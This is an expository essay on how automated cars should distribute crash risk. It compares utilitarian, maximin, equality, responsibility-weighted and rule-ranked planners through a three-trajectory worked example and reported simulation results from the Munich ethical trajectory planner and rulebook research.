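Sen's objection has little force for a planner that recognises only two outcomes, seriously injured or not, because a two-point scale has no intermediate value to argue about. It matters when the planner grades injuries. Asking people what risk of death they would accept to avoid a broken leg gives Harsanyi's kind of number. Their answers reflect how cautious they are about gambles as well as how bad they think each injury is.

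### Who bears the harm

Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism treats people as mere containers of utility, of no more individual interest than petrol tanks are in a study of national fuel consumption. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) includes a driving case that illustrates the problem. In a tunnel with one lane each way, a drunk driver swerves into the path of an automated car. If the automated car continues straight, its passenger and the drunk driver die. If it turns left, it kills a motorcyclist but saves them both. Under the total-harm rule, the car should turn left because fewer people die, even though one of the two people saved caused the danger.

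A utilitarian can answer that somebody will suffer whatever the car does, and that sparing the motorcyclist means a second death. In the three-trajectory example, choosing B over A prevents about 114 serious injuries in 1,000 repetitions. Most people are pedestrians on some days and cyclists or passengers on others, so a rule that lowers total harm may also lower the risk each of them faces over a lifetime. This argument is weaker for someone who cycles everywhere, whose risk rises from zero under A to 0.180 under B.

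Some simulation evidence suggests that total harm can fall while harm to a vulnerable group rises. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a term for summed risk to the Munich planner and ran both versions in 2,000 simulated scenes. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that the new term had too much weight. The evidence is weak, however, because they also changed the prediction network, and because a single crash, in which one person's harm can reach 1, could account for the rise of 0.34.

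A utilitarian can also reply by considering how people would respond to the rule. Harsanyi distinguished act utilitarians, who judge each act by its own results, from rule utilitarians, who look for the general rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. A cost function is such a rule, since every car with the same software follows it and the public can learn what it does. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the worry that pedestrians will step out in front of automated cars on purpose, knowing the cars will avoid them. If swerving towards cyclists encouraged pedestrians to do this, or frightened people out of cycling, a rule utilitarian would have reason to prefer A or C. But the cyclist's protection would then depend on how other people reacted, and critics think the cyclist deserves it regardless.

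### The motorcyclist with a helmet

Goodall describes a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet, a case the philosopher Patrick Lin made widely known. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm would hit that rider. By the same logic, if it had to hit one of two cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. This seems unfair because the car targets people because they took care or, in the case of the safer car, because they paid for protection.

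A car that minimised expected deaths could also use personal data. Goodall quotes figures that Leonard Evans collected from US crash records for crashes between two otherwise similar drivers. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. If the car could recognise people's sex, age and sobriety, it would steer towards men, the young and the sober.

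Utilitarians usually reply that such a rule would discourage people from wearing helmets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash seriously injures 70% of riders without a helmet and 50% of riders with one. Aiming at the helmeted rider then prevents 0.2 serious injuries on average each time the choice arises. If there are 10,000 ordinary motorcycle crashes for every such choice, the policy does more harm than good if more than one rider in 10,000 stops wearing a helmet because of it. The reply can therefore succeed even if almost all riders sensibly keep their helmets on because ordinary crashes are so much more common.

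Another reply, based on Hare's preference utilitarianism, is that helmeted riders would strongly object to being targeted, and that this objection has to count. But by the same reasoning, a public prejudice against cyclists would also count if enough people held it.

Critics also face a problem, because a ban on ever directing harm towards the better-protected person would rule out the car's choice in C. There, the car puts its occupant at risk to protect the pedestrian and the cyclist, partly because a seat belt and a car body make the occupant less likely to be badly hurt. Few people would call it unfair to consider that protection, and Goodall wants vulnerable road users to come first. A narrower principle might say that nobody should be worse off for a precaution they chose to take, but that could also cover people who chose to buy a heavy car.

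### Buyers and the occupant-first rule

Goodall also asks who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the expense of the buyer's own family. Surveys have found that people are reluctant to buy such a car, and manufacturers have an incentive to respond to that reluctance.

The occupant-first rule chooses the trajectory with the lowest risk to the people in the car. In the example it picks A, where the occupant's risk is 0.009, compared with 0.015 in B and 0.220 in C. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing A instead of B would save about six occupants from serious injury but seriously injure about 120 more people outside the car. A weighted sum would choose A only if it counted the occupant's risk more than 20 times as heavily as anyone else's. Even the benefit to occupants is doubtful, because injury curves are unreliable at such low levels of harm.

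Simulations also suggest that occupants gain little from the rule. Geisslinger and colleagues compared a selfish planner with one that combined several ethical principles. The highest risks to the automated car were similar under both planners, but the highest risks to vulnerable road users were much lower under the combined one. The study did not test the total-harm rule alone.

A utilitarian might nevertheless accept some priority for occupants. Jeromela sets out the argument that if automated cars regularly sacrificed their passengers, nobody would buy them, and the roads would remain more dangerous than they need to be. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 serious injuries a year in some region, and a complete switch to automated cars would reduce that to 500 under the occupant-first rule or 495 under the total-harm rule. If more than about 1% of drivers refused to switch because of the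 total-harm rule, it would lead to more injuries than the occupant-first rule.

The argument depends on the cars being much safer than human drivers and on buyers caring about a rule that will almost never affect them. It is weaker where people hail driverless taxis instead of buying cars, or where the law imposes the same rule on every manufacturer. Buyers might well vote for a rule that they would not choose when buying a car, because each gains a little from a car that favours its own occupants but loses from everyone else's. Goodall warns that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers inside a neural network, and that outsiders might discover it only from years of crash statistics.

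## Spreading risk fairly between road users

A rule that minimises total risk treats a risk of 0.2 to one person as equal to a risk of 0.1 to each of two people. Anyone who thinks B is unfair to the cyclist probably disagrees. Alternative rules give priority to the worst-off person, to equal shares of risk, or to people who did nothing to cause the danger.

### The worst-off person

Rawls's choosers, like Harsanyi's, do not know which position they will occupy, but they do not assume an equal chance of each. They make the worst position as good as possible instead of maximising the average.

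The philosopher Derek Leben applied Rawls's reasoning to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Leben's algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then picks the action whose lowest probability is highest. If the probability of escaping serious injury stands in for survival, the lowest values in the example are 0.685 in A (the pedestrian), 0.820 in B (the cyclist) and 0.780 in C (the occupant). Leben's rule therefore picks B, as the total-harm rule did.

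The Munich planner has a maximin term too, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave out the probability of a collision:

J_M(u) = [max over i of H_i(u)]^γ,

where H_i(u) is the harm to person i and γ is an exponent of at least 1 that brings the term into the same range as the others. The largest harms are 0.35 in A, 0.60 in B and 0.22 in C, so this version picks C. It ignores the fact that the car has only a 30% chance of hitting the cyclist in B.

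One term is meant to consider harm separately, since a high chance of a small injury and a low chance of a grave one can produce the same risk. The harm scale does not serve that purpose well, because a harm of 0.60 means that a serious injury is more likely than at 0.35, not that the injury would be more severe. The term therefore includes the probability of serious injury in a collision but leaves out the probability of the collision itself, although the cyclist's danger depends on both.

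*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi's 1975 reply to Rawls, criticizes maximin for ignoring probability. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, here a bad job and death, so someone who follows it stays in New York however safe flying is. Rawls defended maximin only under special conditions, including that the choosers have no reliable probabilities, but a planner does have probabilities, though imperfect ones.

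Keeling's *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) also rejected Leben's version. Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) report one of Keeling's objections, that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Their own example compares two options. In the first, one person has a 1% chance of the greatest possible harm and a crowd is safe. In the second, that person and the whole crowd are certain to suffer a harm of 0.99. Maximin applied to harm alone picks the second option, however large the crowd.

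Leben's use of probabilities avoids that result but leaves the underlying problem. It would still justify raising ten people's risk from 0 to 0.17 each in order to lower the cyclist's from 0.180 to 0.179.

Some theories fall between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2025) discusses one by the philosopher Lara Buchak. She starts with a theory of how one cautious person may choose and extends it to distribution between people, giving more weight to the worse-off but still counting everyone. One version gives the worst-off of three people a weight of 5, the next 3 and the best-off 1. Dividing the weighted total by 9 gives scores of 0.178 for A, 0.107 for B and 0.127 for C, where lower is better.

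Trajectory B is the best choice under every set of rank weights that never gives a better-off person more weight than a worse-off one, from equal weights to maximin applied to risk. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore does not protect the cyclist in this example, because the worst-off person in each of the other trajectories is in more danger than the cyclist in B.

### Equal shares

The Munich equality term is the average gap between the risks to two people:

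J_E(u) = Σ |R_i(u) − R_j(u)| / (n(n − 1)/2),

where the sum runs over all pairs and n is the number of people. In B, the risks are 0.015, 0.180 and 0.015. The gaps are 0.165, 0.165 and 0, which average 0.11. The averages for A and C are 0.21 and about 0.147, so equality also picks B.

The obvious weakness of the equality term is that it can favor outcomes in which people are equally badly off. Geisslinger and colleagues give an example with two options. In the first, two people are certain to die. In the second, one of them has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01 and the other is safe. The equality term scores the first option better because both people face the same risk.

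Less extreme versions can occur on the road. Suppose C exposed both the pedestrian and the cyclist to a risk of 0.06, instead of 0.015 and 0, and left the occupant's risk at 0.220. Its average gap would fall to about 0.107 and C would rank above B, although two people would be worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. It is strongest against people who value equality for its own sake. Someone who only wants to help those in the greatest danger can use a rule like Buchak's, under which extra risk to anyone always makes an option worse.

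### Responsibility

None of these rules considers how the danger arose. The Munich planner does so by discounting the risk to people who are responsible for it. The discount is

J_R(u) = Σ r_i(u) · R_i(u), with 0 ≤ r_i < 1,

which the planner subtracts from its cost. A value of 0 means that the person's risk counts in full, and 0.5 means that it counts half in the total. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude 1, because the total would then ignore that person's safety entirely.

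If the pedestrian crossed illegally and r is 0.5, the weighted totals are 0.167 for A, 0.203 for B and 0.228 for C. The car therefore chooses A, braking in its lane and probably hitting the pedestrian. It switches from B to A once r exceeds 0.38. Since A has a much higher total risk than B before weighting, a discount of that size means accepting much more total risk to spare the cyclist and the occupant.

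Geisslinger and colleagues recognise three grounds for responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each road user could physically and legally reach next, and a collision outside that area counts against the road user who left it. The second is the danger a vehicle poses through its mass and speed, for which every motorised road user receives a small r. The third is a road user's room to act, which makes the driver behind responsible for a rear-end collision.

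These grounds can conflict. If the pedestrian crossed legally and the occupant received an r of just over 0.12 for travelling in a heavy car, C would have the lowest total and the car would hit the barrier. That discount is easier to defend for someone who bought a large car than for someone who hailed the nearest taxi.

The researchers leave the values of r to future work, and these values will be hard to set. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's contrast between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is fleeing for their life. The planner would detect the same rule violation in both cases. Geisslinger also points out that it might assign responsibility to a driver who swerved to avoid a third vehicle outside the range of the automated vehicle's sensors.

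Discounting the protection of people who step into the road carelessly could discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars on purpose, but small children would not understand the incentive. It is also not obvious that someone should lose half of their protection for a careless step, since the ordinary legal penalty for crossing against a red light is a small fine.

### Claims of different strength

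Responsibility is only one possible reason to weight people's risks differently. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose a more general approach, ethical valence theory, in which every road user around the car has a claim on how it behaves. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), a later account of the theory, explains that each claim carries a valence, a weight that depends on what the public finds acceptable. The criteria can include age group, gender and type of road user. The valence is meant to change the outcome when comparing physical harm alone might lead to an unacceptable decision.

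In the example, a valence that added just over 14% to the cyclist's weight would make the car choose C. Justifying the extra weight by the cyclist's vulnerability would count that vulnerability twice, because the harm estimate of 0.60 already reflects the lack of a car body. A better reason would be that the cyclist is uninvolved, which the harm estimate does not cover.

Evans and colleagues want a method that can accommodate several "moral positions" and help evaluate whether the public would accept a car's decisions. They do not claim to say what morality requires. This makes the theory flexible, but it also allows the public's prejudices to affect the calculation. If a society valued men's safety above women's, a valence based on acceptability could reproduce that preference. The Munich planner excludes criteria such as sex from the start.

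### Four principles in one formula

Geisslinger and colleagues add their principles together. With a correction from Geisslinger's thesis, the risk term is

J_Risk(u) = w_B [J_B(u) − J_R(u) / n] + w_M J_M(u) + w_E J_E(u),

where J_B is the average risk per person and the w's are weights. The bracket is an average in which each person's risk counts (1 − r_i) times.

The 2022 preprint subtracts J_B where this formula subtracts J_R, which would cancel out the average risk, but the surrounding text makes clear that the researchers meant J_R. The thesis also divides J_R by n, which matters because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. Without the division, a pedestrian with an r of 0.5 in a group of three would have a weight of 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The planner would then lower its cost function by putting the pedestrian in more danger. Geisslinger wanted to rule this out, since the discount is supposed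 to settle trade-offs and not to punish anyone.

The equality term can have a similar effect. If the risk to the one safest person rises by a small amount ε and nothing else changes, the average-risk term adds w_B ε / n to the cost and the equality term subtracts 2 w_E ε / n. The cost therefore falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Equal weights meet this condition, so leveling down, which here means making the safest person worse off without helping anyone else, lowers the planner's cost.

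When the formula is applied to the example with equal weights and no responsibility discount, the result depends on γ. The three terms add up as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.108 | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| Average gap | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.147 |
| Largest harm, γ = 1 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.220 |
| Sum, γ = 1 | 0.668 | 0.780 | 0.445 |
| Largest harm, γ = 7 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
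| Sum, γ = 7 | 0.319 | 0.208 | 0.225 |

C wins for whole-number exponents up to 6, and B wins from 7 upwards. Geisslinger sets γ empirically, so that maximin costs are on average about as large as the other costs. In this example, that adjustment determines whether the car swerves towards a cyclist or into a barrier.

Halving the pedestrian's weight no longer leads to A for any γ, because the pedestrian still counts in full in the equality and maximin terms. Responsibility therefore has less influence in the combined formula than the rule "count this person half" suggests.

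### The planner in simulation

In the 2022 preprint, published in a journal in 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The combined planner gave equal weight to average risk, equality and maximin. The selfish planner accounted only for the automated car's risk, and the standard planner did not account for risk. The researchers left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react, so the automated car always had the duty to avoid a collision.

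The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone relative to the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner also shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car, and their risk fell by more than the car's rose. The crashes supported this less clearly, because harm to other road users was similar under the two planners. The researchers attribute this partly to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents.

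Geisslinger's thesis repeated the test with weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, taken from an online survey. At those weights the incentive to level down disappears, because 0.12 is less than half of 0.53. The thesis also tested each principle alone. The table adds up the harm from all crashes, and the "others" column includes vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Automated car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
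|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91. Harm rose by 0.51 for the automated car and by about twice as much, 1.07, for the remaining road users, who were mostly people in other vehicles.

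The fairness terms contributed little. A planner that only minimised average risk did slightly better than the combined one in every column except vulnerable road users, where it did worse by 0.08. A single crash can raise these figures by as much as 1, so a difference of 0.08 is too small to be meaningful. Most of the protection for pedestrians and cyclists came from simply including their risk in the calculation.

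Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk. Although it is meant to protect the worst-off, it caused more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as the average-risk rule. This fits Harsanyi's objection. A planner that ignores probability may avoid a severe but unlikely collision by moving towards a likely one. Equality alone protected vulnerable road users best, but harm to the automated car was 5.42 higher than under the average-risk rule, while total harm to others hardly changed.

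These totals do not predict injuries on real roads, because some scenarios were deliberately dangerous and a vehicle that cannot react may slowly run into the back of the automated car in a way that a human driver would not. The differences between planners were hard to see in most individual scenarios, although in a few the preferred positions two seconds ahead were more than 10 m apart.

When the Technical University of Munich announced the work, the planner had not yet driven on a road, but the university planned to test the software in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The code is public in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository, which includes the settings for all three planners in the original test.

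Later researchers have built on the Munich risk measure in other ways. Wei and Wang's 2023 version changed the prediction network and the risk term, while Li and Okhrin replaced the hand-built choice of manoeuvre in 2025 with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Their software earns rewards for ordinary driving goals and incurs a separate cost for risk to road users. Training looks for a driving policy π that solves

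max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [G(π) − λ(D(π) − η)],

where G is the expected reward, D is the expected cost of risk over time and η is the limit on that cost. The multiplier λ works as a price for risk. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training replays them more often than ordinary ones.

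Li and Okhrin found that the method reduced risk compared with other learning methods and maintained driving performance. Engineers have to choose η instead of setting λ by hand. A limit on expected cost also does not guarantee fairness, because a policy could stay below the limit and still put most of the risk on cyclists, unless the cost itself penalises that.

### Can rival principles be added together?

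Utilitarians hold that the spread of risk does not matter once the total is fixed, while strict followers of maximin hold that no reduction in the total can justify a worse outcome for the worst-off person. Neither group has any reason to accept a formula that gives one view 53% of the weight and the other 35%.

The formula makes more sense as a single view that values several things. Someone can care about total risk, the worst-off person and equality without contradiction, just as a patient can care about both the length and quality of life. Geisslinger and colleagues compare the problem to allocating scarce medical treatments such as donor organs, for which ethicists have also proposed combining principles. They argue that each principle alone leads to unacceptable results in some cases, so they seem to see the principles as partial considerations, not complete theories.

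A view of this kind still needs a consistent trade-off between its considerations, and the Munich formula lacks one. In the example with equal weights and γ = 7, the car chooses B. Suppose seven more people are standing on a distant pavement, where none of the trajectories can endanger them. The average risk and the average gap shrink because n rises from 3 to 10, but the largest harm stays the same. B's score becomes 0.089 and C's becomes 0.070, so the car hits the barrier instead, which changes who gets hurt. The formula divides the other terms by the number of people to make them independent of it, but it does not divide the maximin term, so the balance between the principles still changes with the size of the crowd.

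The weights could instead express moral uncertainty. An engineer may believe that one theory is correct but not know which. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim took up this problem for automated cars in a 2017 chapter and explored an approach based on expected moral value. It multiplies the value that each theory assigns to an option by the probability that the theory is correct, and adds up the results:

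EMV(u) = Σ P(T) · V_T(u),

where T stands for a theory. The weights in this formula are degrees of belief, so arguments should determine them. Survey answers would matter only as evidence about which theory is right.

Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.6 to the total-harm rule and 0.4 to maximin applied to harm, and each theory's scores run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. Under the total-harm rule, A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 0.78. Under maximin, A scores 0.66, B scores 0 and C scores 1. The expected values are about 0.26 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.87 for C. An engineer who followed only the more probable theory would choose B, but C has the higher expected value because it scores nearly as well as B under that theory and much better under maximin.

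The result depends on the assumption that both theories have the same amount at stake. If the gap between best and worst were ten times as large for the total-harm rule, B would score 6.0 and C about 5.1. Nothing in either theory establishes how their scales compare, and no experiment could. Comparing the utilities of two people raises the same difficulty.

Absolute prohibitions fit even less well. If a theory forbids the car to swerve into a bystander and the engineer gives that act a large but finite negative value, saving enough lives will outweigh it, so the prohibition is no longer absolute. If the value is negative infinity, the prohibition outweighs any number of lives, even if the engineer thinks the theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

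## Duties, prohibitions and ranked rules

A planner can enforce a prohibition without assigning it a weight by removing every trajectory that violates it before scoring the rest. If swerving into bystanders is prohibited, the planner rejects the swerve no matter how many people it would save. Someone still has to decide which duties a car has and what it should do when it cannot fulfil them all.

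### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot thought that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, illustrates the difference with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear the road only by pushing the boulder down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car, but he would die because of the delay. Pushing the boulder seems wrong and driving on seems permissible, although the same two lives are at stake.

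On Woollard's account, a person does harm when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. There is such a chain if Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls into Victor and kills him. If Bob merely drives on, his only link to Victor's death is that his car was not in the boulder's way, which is a background condition rather than a step in the chain.

In the three-trajectory example, this distinction does not favour any option. The car is moving under its own power and hits somebody or something in all three, so it seems to do harm whether it brakes in its lane or swerves. The distinction would matter if a runaway lorry were heading for a pedestrian and a nearby automated car could block it. A duty not to do harm would not require the car to put its occupant in the lorry's path.

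Woollard doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies unchanged to cars. She defends the distinction by arguing that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may not intrude on them and the owners may sometimes refuse to give them up to help others. A pedestrian's body is just as much their own when a machine hits it. But a car has no life of its own to protect, so its permission to stand by would have to come from the interests of its passengers or owner. Public expectations also matter. If everyone came to take it for granted that automated cars would block runaway lorries, a car that failed to do so might count as doing harm. Woollard concludes that society may end up negotiating new distinctions for cars instead of discovering how the old ones apply.

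### Uninvolved people and lane boundaries

A duty not to move danger onto an uninvolved person excludes B, which raises the cyclist's risk from 0 to 0.180. If the car then minimises total risk among the remaining trajectories, it chooses C and hits the barrier. Over 1,000 repetitions, C leads to about 25 more serious injuries than B. The choice of C assumes that the occupant counts as involved, for instance because they chose to travel in the car that endangers the pedestrian. If not, the duty also excludes C, and the car brakes in its lane.

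The duty also needs a threshold. The bell curves that describe other people's movements never fall to zero, so almost any manoeuvre adds a little risk for somebody. Suppose the planner forbids adding more than 0.05 to any uninvolved person's risk. It would reject a swerve that adds 0.051 to one cyclist's risk but accept one that adds 0.049 to the risk of each of ten cyclists, even though the second would seriously injure about one cyclist in every two such swerves. Capping the total added risk for all uninvolved people would prevent this, but it requires adding up harm across people, which many deontologists want to avoid.

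A strict duty to stay in the lane leaves only A. The duty has a justification, since people, including the cyclist, rely on lanes to know where to expect vehicles. It is also much easier to check than a duty about risk. But it would forbid the swerve even if the cyclist were not there. The pedestrian would then face a risk of 0.315 instead of 0.015 just to keep the car in its lane. Lane keeping therefore has to give way to more important duties, which requires ranking them.

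### Is "maintain course" Kantian?

Kant's ban on using people as instruments gives little support for calling staying on course the Kantian option, despite his reputation for strict rules. In B, the car would not use the cyclist for anything, since the swerve would protect the pedestrian at least as well if the next lane were empty. Pushing the man off the footbridge does use him, because his body is what stops the trolley. One 2026 experiment, covered in a later section, trained a driving policy labelled "Kantian".

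*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) starts instead from Kant's philosophy of law. Kant separated duties of right, which the state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which depend on a person's motives. Duties of right concern only outward behaviour, so a machine can fulfil them without having motives. An action is right in this sense if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Kant held that killing an innocent person to save one's own life is still wrong, even though no punishment could deter it. This principle would count against a car that swerved into a cyclist to save its occupant, but it does not settle the three-trajectory example, where the car also threatens the pedestrian.

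In Foot's tram case, the driver breaks a strict duty not to kill whichever track the tram takes. Foot's answer was that the driver should break as few such duties as possible. The paper objects that if justice forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, it is unclear why preventing five violations should be an exception. Kant denied that duties could conflict. The paper interprets this denial as a demand on the legal system, under which the state may not enforce two duties that nobody could keep together and has to revise them until they are consistent.

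On that interpretation, a Kantian legislature could resolve the conflict by requiring cars to stay in their lanes, but presumably also by requiring them to swerve towards fewer people. Kant's principles do not single out the first rule. The paper also sets aside cases in which one party's fault or an existing law already removes one of the duties, as happens in many real crashes.

### Duties as constraints in a controller

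Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, connect this debate to the mathematics of steering and braking. A controller's cost function resembles consequentialism because it compares the results of actions. A constraint resembles a deontological rule because it removes some actions from the comparison. One of their cost functions, for following a path while steering smoothly, is

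J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|,

where e(i) is the car's distance from the desired path at time step i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path.

Gerdes and Thornton advise against adding collisions to this sum with a weight many orders of magnitude above the others, partly because it can make the calculation unstable and the controls jump. They also think such a weight obscures the priorities, since a car should avoid a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer. They therefore make collision avoidance a constraint, so the controller considers only paths that avoid other road users.

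Gerdes and Thornton's simulations show the disadvantage of treating every rule as a hard constraint. If lane boundaries are hard constraints, a car that finds an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road stops behind it and stays there, blocking the road for everyone else. If crossing a boundary only has a cost, the car can pass on the left or use the shoulder. Gerdes and Thornton suggest using constraints for collisions and costs for traffic law, noting that human drivers also weigh traffic rules against other aims, for example when they cross a double yellow line to get around a parked van. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) extends this work.

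In a crash-unavoidable situation, there may be no trajectory that satisfies all the constraints. Engineers usually handle this with slack variables, which measure how far the controller has to relax each constraint. In a simple version, the controller minimises

J(u) + Σ ρ_k s_k, subject to g_k(u) ≤ s_k and s_k ≥ 0,

where g_k(u) is the amount by which trajectory u breaks rule k, s_k is the slack and ρ_k is a very large weight. If the car can obey every rule, all the slacks are zero and the extra term vanishes. If it can't, the controller compares violations by their weighted size. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that this brings back consequentialist reasoning exactly when there is a dilemma.

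One proposal gives the car three rules, in descending order of importance: it should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist, it should not hit another vehicle, and it should not hit any other object. In the three-trajectory example, the chance of hitting the pedestrian is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in both B and C, but B adds a 0.3 chance of hitting the cyclist, so the car takes C.

These rules are attractive because the car only has to recognise what is in front of it, which is easier than predicting injuries. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules will sometimes lead to worse outcomes overall, such as major property damage to avoid a minor injury. A more serious problem is that the rules count hitting the barrier as a collision with an object, although there is a person in the car. If the harm to the occupant at the barrier were 0.90 instead of 0.22, the rules would still choose C, with a total risk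 of 0.915.

### How a rulebook ranks trajectories

A planner can also apply a ranking directly. It compares trajectories on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. This is a lexicographic order, named after how a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. In 2020, Hong Wang and colleagues published a controller for ethical decisions that works this way.

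The most developed system of ranked rules is the rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues designed for nuTonomy's cars and described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule, for example, might measure how long the car was above the limit. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better.

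The following rulebook for the three-trajectory example has its most important rule at the top. The times outside the lane are invented.

| Rule | A: brake in lane | C: swerve into the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to uninvolved people (the cyclist) | 0 | 0 |
| Total risk | 0.324 | 0.235 |
| Time outside the lane | 0 s | 1 s |

C does worse than A only on lane keeping and does better on total risk, which ranks higher, so C is at least as good as A. A does worse than C on total risk, and the two tie on the only higher rule, so A is not at least as good as C. C is therefore the better option. If lane keeping ranked above total risk, the car would brake in its lane and probably hit the pedestrian.

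A rulebook may also leave two rules unranked. If it does not rank total risk against lane keeping, neither A nor C is better and the manufacturer can choose. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage for minor matters, such as how much room to leave beside a parked car. They want regulators to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. Their company's software used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

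Strict rankings are fragile when rules measure continuous quantities, because exact ties are rare and the lower rules almost never apply. If C raised the cyclist's risk from zero to one in a million, the top rule would require A, even though A is much more dangerous for the pedestrian. Similarly, a car that strictly ranked avoiding risk to others above making progress would never drive, because driving always adds some risk.

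Ignoring small differences can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose the planner treats risks within 0.05 of each other as tied and then compares discomfort. Three trajectories have risks of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 and discomfort scores of 3, 2 and 1. The middle trajectory beats the safest on comfort and loses to the riskiest on comfort, but the safest beats the riskiest on risk, so no trajectory is best. Sorting risks into fixed bands prevents this cycle, but a tiny difference then matters if it crosses the edge of a band.

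### When every trajectory breaks the top rule

Censi and colleagues define rulebooks with "no concept of infeasibility", so a rulebook always ranks the available outcomes, however bad they are. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The planner then picks the outcome with the least violation, which means it still compares amounts of harm within the top rank.

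In the example, all three trajectories break a rule against endangering anyone. If the planner measures the violation by total risk, it chooses B, as a utilitarian planner would. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) allow a rule to combine its violations by adding them up or by taking the largest. The choice between the total-harm rule and maximin therefore arises again within a single rule. When several rules have equal rank, they compare trajectories by their largest violation of any of those rules. In one of their examples, two trajectories break rules of the same rank, with largest violations of 0.1 and 0.4, and the first is preferred whatever its comfort score.

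Their planner first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group, then the next group alone, then both, and continues upwards until it finds a trajectory that obeys the remaining rules. It has at most eight combinations to try with three groups, and 4,096 with twelve.

The order of the rules can also override the comparison of harm. Censi and colleagues tested a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one of them in the car's own lane. They limited braking to 3.5 m/s², at which the car needs about 12.9 m to stop. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane because this gave it more distance to slow down before impact. When they ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit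 the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

Many people would agree with accepting a slightly faster crash to avoid being at fault. But the ranking sets no limit on the difference in speed, so the car would accept a crash at 40 km/h caused by someone else to avoid a bump at 2 km/h for which it was at fault. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might welcome such a rule, but it is hard to defend to the people in either vehicle.

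### Why a strict ranking is not a score

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. A car's cost function therefore cannot represent a rule that always puts risk first and uses discomfort only to break ties, if both can take any value from 0 to 1.

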